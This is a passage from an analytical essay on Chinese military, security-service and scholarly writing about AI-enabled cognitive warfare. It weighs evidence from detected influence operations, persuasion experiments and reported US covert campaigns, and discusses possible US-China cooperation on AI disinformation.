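Operations that outsiders have caught in progress look much more modest. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. One group produced comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. Together, the groups made posts and political cartoons about data centres and tariffs, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates,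 OpenAI says* (2026). TechNews' *OpenAI 示警：中國繼續利用 AI 煽動美民眾對抗川普政策* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the operations were small, ran mainly from late 2025 to early 2026, and spread little on social media.

TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) points out that the data-centre campaign used accurate information, so the deception was about who was speaking. OpenAI needs data centres and therefore has an interest in linking critics of them to China. Its finding that the campaign barely spread is more believable because it does not serve that interest. The company's next report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covered Russia and Iran. When OpenAI made similar accusations against China in October 2025, the Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed them as groundless.

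Taiwan has the longest record of being targeted by such operations. Anonymous Taiwanese officials blamed the PLA for online interference in the 2018 local elections, although some researchers suspected Party departments or private contractors. In 2017, a student at a PLA institute had published an article on how to sound Taiwanese when posting on one of the island's most popular forums.

*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes an AI prompt from 2026 with a similar aim. Researchers led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the editing history of a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The prompt was an instruction to rewrite text in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience while preserving historical accuracy, and someone had deleted it within two minutes. It is good evidence of the intended audience,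 but it doesn't show who ordered the article.

In March 2026, Meta described a separate network from China whose operators posed as Taiwanese and criticised the island's ruling party on several Facebook pages. They spent $15,000 on advertising, a small budget for a campaign aimed at a population of 23 million. The network apparently relied on people rather than AI to coordinate its accounts.

More sophisticated accounts appeared before Taiwan's local elections of November 2026. Vanderbilt researchers found AI-generated personas that promoted pro-Beijing narratives, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Barnes (2026) reports in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* that the accounts begin with posts about food, animals and celebrities, or with sexualised images, and probably belong to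 a group aligned with the Chinese government. They resemble the agents in recent PLA papers more closely than Meta's network did, but their existence doesn't show that voters listened to them.

Taiwan's National Security Bureau also reports that Chinese disinformation and bot activity rose sharply in 2025. The bureau is a party to the conflict, and its figures measure the amount of activity rather than its effects. Beijing, in turn, accuses Taiwan of psychological warfare. In October 2025, police in the Chinese city of Xiamen offered rewards for information on 18 Taiwanese officers they accused of conducting it against the mainland.

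All these findings are biased towards operations clumsy enough to be caught. OpenAI can observe only people who use its products, but the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes how PLA researchers also adapt open-source models. Better campaigns may have gone unnoticed, but that possibility is not evidence that they exist.

### How much the texts reveal about China's plans

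Analysts at RAND and Jamestown tend to treat PLA writing as a guide to what the military intends. According to The Washington Times (2024), a RAND study of Li Bicheng, a leading researcher on online influence, concluded from Li's writings that the PLA had begun using AI and planned more sophisticated bots. *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith, 2024) concludes from PLA research on translation tools that the PLA can conduct cognitive domain operations almost anywhere. But such operations also require accounts that people trust and arguments that work in another country's politics.

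The best reason to take the texts seriously is a proposal published in March 2025 in *Military Art*, a restricted journal overseen by the Central Military Commission. It describes how to defeat an unnamed city, evidently Taipei, by breaking its people's will to fight, and treats effects on what people think as being as important as firepower. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga stress that the proposal is not doctrine and describe its goals as aspirational. They take it seriously because of the journal's standing, the authors' positions and the proposal's fit with official strategy. They suggest watching whether the idea appears in military exercises and whether China keeps investing in the capabilities it would need.

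Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, is more sceptical. Takagi analysed essays on military theory published in PLA Daily in 2023 and 2024, and found that they focused mostly on practical uses of AI, such as decision support and unmanned weapons. The essays discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion, and Takagi concludes that the most ambitious concepts "remain largely theoretical". By contrast, Gershaneck (2026), in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, writes that the Party seeks an unprecedented capacity for "mind control", a reading Takagi considers a common misunderstanding.

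The operations found so far support Takagi's view, since none comes close to controlling anyone's mind. But PLA Daily is a public newspaper, and the Taipei proposal suggests that military authors may be bolder when they don't expect foreign readers.

Procurement is better evidence than either kind of article because it commits money. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* studies what the PLA seeks to acquire and finds that it favours prototypes and short deadlines. The Pentagon's report on China's military, quoted in Class FM's *China counting on cyber-psychological cocktail to expand dominance*, says the PLA "probably intends" to use cognitive domain operations to deter outside intervention in a war or to polarise a society.

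PLA articles also borrow from American ones, sometimes inaccurately. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found a PLA article that wrongly described a 2016 US Army manual as focused on winning the advantage in the cognitive domain. The article seems to have relied on other Chinese articles instead of the manual. An American analyst may mistake such a misreading of an American document for a Chinese plan.

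## Warnings from Chinese security scholars and the Ministry of State Security

PLA authors treat cognitive warfare as a means of fighting, while civilian scholars and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) mostly treat it as a foreign threat to China. The scholars and the MSS argue that AI makes this threat much worse, and researchers can test at least part of that argument.

### Jia and Wang's argument

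Jia and Wang take their definition of cognitive warfare almost word for word from NATO Allied Command Transformation's 2023 text. They add that cognitive warfare requires technical and physical capabilities and so is more than propaganda, although it still centers on getting information to an audience. They think it works because people take mental shortcuts. People tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, and to discount evidence against what they already believe.

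Jia and Wang first argue that professionals need hours or days to produce a persuasive article or video and often misjudge foreign audiences, while generative AI can do the work in minutes. An automated system could also follow trending topics and write about them without help. They compare relying on human writers to mounting Napoleonic cannon on a starship. The evidence for faster production is good, since anyone can check how fast a chatbot writes. But faster production makes a campaign more effective only if a shortage of text was holding it back, and the Chinese operations that OpenAI caught seem to have lacked readers instead.

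Jia and Wang then argue that messages can evolve. In biology, a larger population contains more variants, so one is more likely to thrive. Propagandists used to write too few messages for this to happen, but with AI they could release thousands and let audiences pass on the ones that work. Their example is the US navy secretary's 2023 claim that China built warships with slave labour, which they call a crude falsehood that convinced almost nobody outside the United States. They expect AI to produce thousands of similar claims, a few of which would suit people of a particular nationality, class or level of education. They are inferring this, since they describe no message that evolved this way. The messages audiences like to share also may not be the ones that change their minds.

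Jia and Wang next claim that false and useless material will pollute information for years and crowd out better sources. They do offer experiments for this claim. In February 2025 they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for ten short false reports that scientists had found alien life. The model invented data, institutions and interviews, then wrote a press release summarising the reports. They also cite a 2024 study by Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun, who gave ChatGPT outlines of 173 American actions abroad since 1950, such as sanctions and military interventions. Asked to summarise the events and motives, ChatGPT made the actions look more justified than the source texts did.

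As Jia and Wang describe them, both experiments tested only what models write. The results show that models can produce convincing falsehoods and slanted history, but not that either changes readers' views of the world. A slant that a model picked up from its training data is also warfare only if somebody intended it.

Jia and Wang end their argument with three ways that changed beliefs could lead to conflict. First impressions are powerful, so governments have a reason to strike first, and no arms control treaty restrains them. Constant talk of foreign threats could become self-fulfilling if it leads governments to overreact. And a campaign against a fragile state could cause unrest that draws in larger powers. Jia and Wang give no case in which AI-generated material caused or worsened a conflict between states. The self-fulfilling threat is the most convincing, but it also applies to China,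 where officials who constantly read about American cognitive warfare may start to see attacks where there are none.

The article's main weakness is its handling of evidence about the United States. Jia and Wang treat Western accusations of forced labour as lies without examining them, although the UN human rights office raised concerns in 2022 about coercion in Xinjiang's labour programmes. In a footnote they concede that closing the US Agency for International Development in 2025 should have weakened American operations, at least for a while. But they then argue that the attacks will continue because AI is cheap and Washington is inclined to use disinformation, so it is hard to see what evidence would make them lower their estimate of the threat.

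They are also pessimistic about remedies. They write that AI changes faster than international rules and that people's dependence on it may irreversibly alter human thinking. They end by calling for more research across disciplines.

### Engineers and police scholars

*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* expresses more confidence about solutions. It was written by engineers affiliated with Fudan University and a national research centre for digital switching systems in Zhengzhou. The centre is based at the PLA's Information Engineering University, so the work is not purely civilian.

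They define a "cognitive game" as a contest between at least two sides over what people believe, doubt or have never heard of. In their example, someone told that an object is red may doubt it, believe it after seeing the object, then doubt it again on learning that a red lamp was shining on it. An attacker tries to move ideas between these categories in other people's minds while hiding its own intentions. AI makes the contest more consequential because people hand over more of their thinking to machines, first observing the world and eventually making decisions.

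Their remedy is a "mimicry agent", an AI system that behaves like a human user on social media. Groups of these agents would identify harmful content, comment on it, argue with other users and generate material in line with "mainstream values". Some would act as leaders, others as followers or "roadblocks". This is a bot network, and it closely resembles what TC260 listed a year later as a cognitive risk. The engineers call it defence, but it would deceive users who believed they were arguing with fellow citizens. The paper includes no experiment to test whether the agents would work.

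He (何) and Li (李) teach or study at the People's Public Security University, a police university in Beijing. Their paper *认知域的智能博弈* (2026) defines the threat as AI-assisted confrontation between intelligence services, in three stages. An adversary gathers intelligence (infiltration), avoids counter-intelligence (evasion), and then fixes new beliefs in the target population (solidification).

Their main contribution is a "risk spiral" model, in which the official narrative loses influence, social consensus splits, the government responds too slowly, and the delay makes the original disorder worse. They support the model with case analysis and deduction. To break the spiral, they recommend countermeasures for each stage of an attack, as well as longer-term work on governance.

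The spiral describes some crises reasonably well. During an epidemic, for example, a slow official response can let rumours spread, which then make the response harder. But He and Li count disorder in the "mainstream narrative" as damage in itself. In their model, public disbelief in a false official statement would therefore count as the start of a crisis, even though it might help correct the error.

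### The minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reprinted it. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, calls the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI.

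Chen lists six risks, which appear in full in a summary on the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界, 2026):

- damage to political, institutional and ideological security;
- faster and cheaper cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
- espionage and leaks, including leaks by Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products;
- technological monopoly, by which Chen means export controls, closed models and control of industry standards;
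- strain on social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned data and laws that lag behind;
- changes in warfare, including the use of AI to shape perceptions in the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel.

Chen puts the political risk first, writing that "hostile forces" and people with "ulterior motives" use deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours and stir up antagonism. Chen calls this public opinion warfare and cognitive warfare against China, but identifies no specific operation or perpetrator in the passage.

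Chen reports that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026. This shows how important the technology has become, but it is weak evidence of exposure to foreign propaganda, because companies that run public chatbots in China must already follow its content rules.

Chen's remedies are mostly administrative. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that gives early warnings, more research on chips and software, and specific laws on AI. These measures would help against hacking and leaks, but officials could not use them to learn whether a rumour had changed anyone's mind, which they would need to know to judge how serious the political risk is.

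Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not discuss China's own offensive cyber operations. The article also does not accuse anyone of using the two American models against China.

### How well AI persuades

The best evidence that AI can persuade people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did, and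 AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The volume of claims explains much of the difference. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. These results support Jia and Wang's belief that volume matters and their worry about falsehoods. But people had agreed to join these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, so the results may not apply to thousands of posts that users scroll past.

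AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The remaining effect was still measurable and larger than what remained of the human persuaders' effect, but it is far from the lasting change in worldview that Jia and Wang predict.

Other studies suggest that AI is a strong persuader, but that personalizing its messages helps less than some Chinese authors expect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages tailored to each person were not much more persuasive than a single generic one, whereas PLA authors and Jia and Wang expect detailed audience profiles to make propaganda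 much more effective.

Disclosure can make chatbots less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions, in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every question. A simpler label had little effect. China's labelling rules require companies to tell people that content was made by AI, which may be less useful than telling them it is intended to persuade.

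The experiments suggest that the threat is real but limited. AI can change minds when people agree to talk to it, but none of these studies tested large numbers of posts on social media. A foreign government that wanted to use AI conversations would first have to control a popular chatbot or get people to talk to its fake accounts. Most of this evidence comes from Western participants, so the effects on Chinese users discussing Chinese politics could be larger or smaller.

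### American operations

Chinese authors have better evidence that the United States tries to influence opinion about China. In March 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a covert campaign on Chinese social media. A small team used fake identities to spread damaging stories about Xi Jinping's government, including claims that Party members were hiding money abroad. Former officials told Reuters that the stories were based on fact. Reuters could not determine what effect the campaign had, or whether it continued under Joe Biden.

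One aim of the covert campaign was to make Chinese leaders waste resources looking for foreign interference. "We wanted them chasing ghosts," a former official said. The campaign's existence confirms part of the ministry's case, but a ministry that sees foreign plots everywhere may be doing what the campaign's planners wanted.

In June 2024, Reuters revealed a Pentagon operation to damage China's reputation abroad, which a senior defence official acknowledged. From 2020 to 2021, the American military used fake accounts to discredit the Chinese vaccine Sinovac in the Philippines, when many people there had no alternative. Reuters found at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it played on Muslims' fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork products. The operation was reckless in a pandemic, though the reporting doesn't show how many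 people refused a vaccine because of it.

Neither operation depended on generative AI, and other American networks of the time had few readers. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that only 19% of the pro-Western covert accounts it examined had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military.

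The Intercept reported in August 2025 that US Special Operations Command was looking for AI agents that could influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments". In 2024, The Intercept reported on an earlier request for technology to create convincing fake people online. Like the PLA's articles on automated personas, these documents describe what a military wants and don't show that the systems exist or work. But they make it unreasonable to dismiss Chinese fears as invented, especially now that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare.

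They don't support Chen's description of an ongoing mass attack on the Chinese public. China blocks most foreign social media and verifies users' identities on its own platforms, so it is a harder target than the Philippines was.

### Who counts as a hostile force

The main objection to Chen's article is that its language can cover Chinese citizens who criticise the government, and the text gives some grounds for this. Chen specifies "foreign" intelligence agencies when discussing espionage but omits the word when discussing political rumours. "Hostile forces" (敌对势力) is an old Party expression for enemies at home as well as abroad, and "people with ulterior motives" is even broader, because it depends on what officials believe about a speaker's intentions. Chen also treats threats to ideology as threats to security, so a critic's argument can count as a security threat even if it is true.

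Officially, Chinese law protects legitimate criticism. Article 35 of the constitution grants freedom of speech. The National Security Law requires the authorities to respect human rights, gives citizens a right to criticise security work, and limits special restrictions on their freedoms to what national security actually needs. Officials can also point out that fabricated videos and bot networks are not ordinary speech, and that other governments act against them too.

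These are real provisions, but they let the security authorities decide what national security requires. Article 51 of the constitution also forbids citizens to use their freedoms in ways that harm the interests of the state. The criminal law makes it an offence to incite subversion by "spreading rumours", and courts have used that article against people for essays they signed in their own names. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion.

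In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading false information after he warned colleagues about a new disease. His warning was essentially right. State investigators found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it, but only after Li had died of Covid-19 and there had been a national outcry. The investigators also attributed some of the public anger to enemies, saying that "hostile forces" were portraying Li as an opponent of the system in order to attack the Party.

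Officials can count domestic dissent as "cognitive warfare", so a rise in the reported total would be poor evidence of more foreign attacks. The ministry could reduce this doubt by publishing the accounts it attributes to foreign services, as Meta and OpenAI sometimes do. The objection doesn't prove, however, that Chen's article is mainly aimed at critics.

### Proposals for cooperation

Some Chinese proposals suggest that governments could manage the problem together. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the CAC announced in October 2023, opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' politics. China Daily reports that Chen also calls for fair and open international rules on AI and denounces "hegemonism" and technological barriers. In a June 2026 Tsinghua University report, the scholar Dong Ting proposed cooperation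 on AI disinformation.

Disinformation is a better starting point than cognitive warfare because the Chinese and US governments can sometimes agree that a particular video is fake, but are unlikely to agree on what counts as interference. China's initiative lists harm to a country's "social system" and "social order" among the things to prevent, and Washington would probably see a promise not to harm them as a promise not to criticise one-party rule. Both governments also run covert operations, which they would have to give up or hide.

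A narrower deal looks more achievable. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither side gave the other a way to verify it. A similar agreement could cover forged orders or speeches by leaders during a military crisis, and set up a channel for either side to ask quickly whether a recording is real. Jia and Wang's fear that false information could push governments into conflict is a good argument for such a channel, even if most of their other predictions are wrong.
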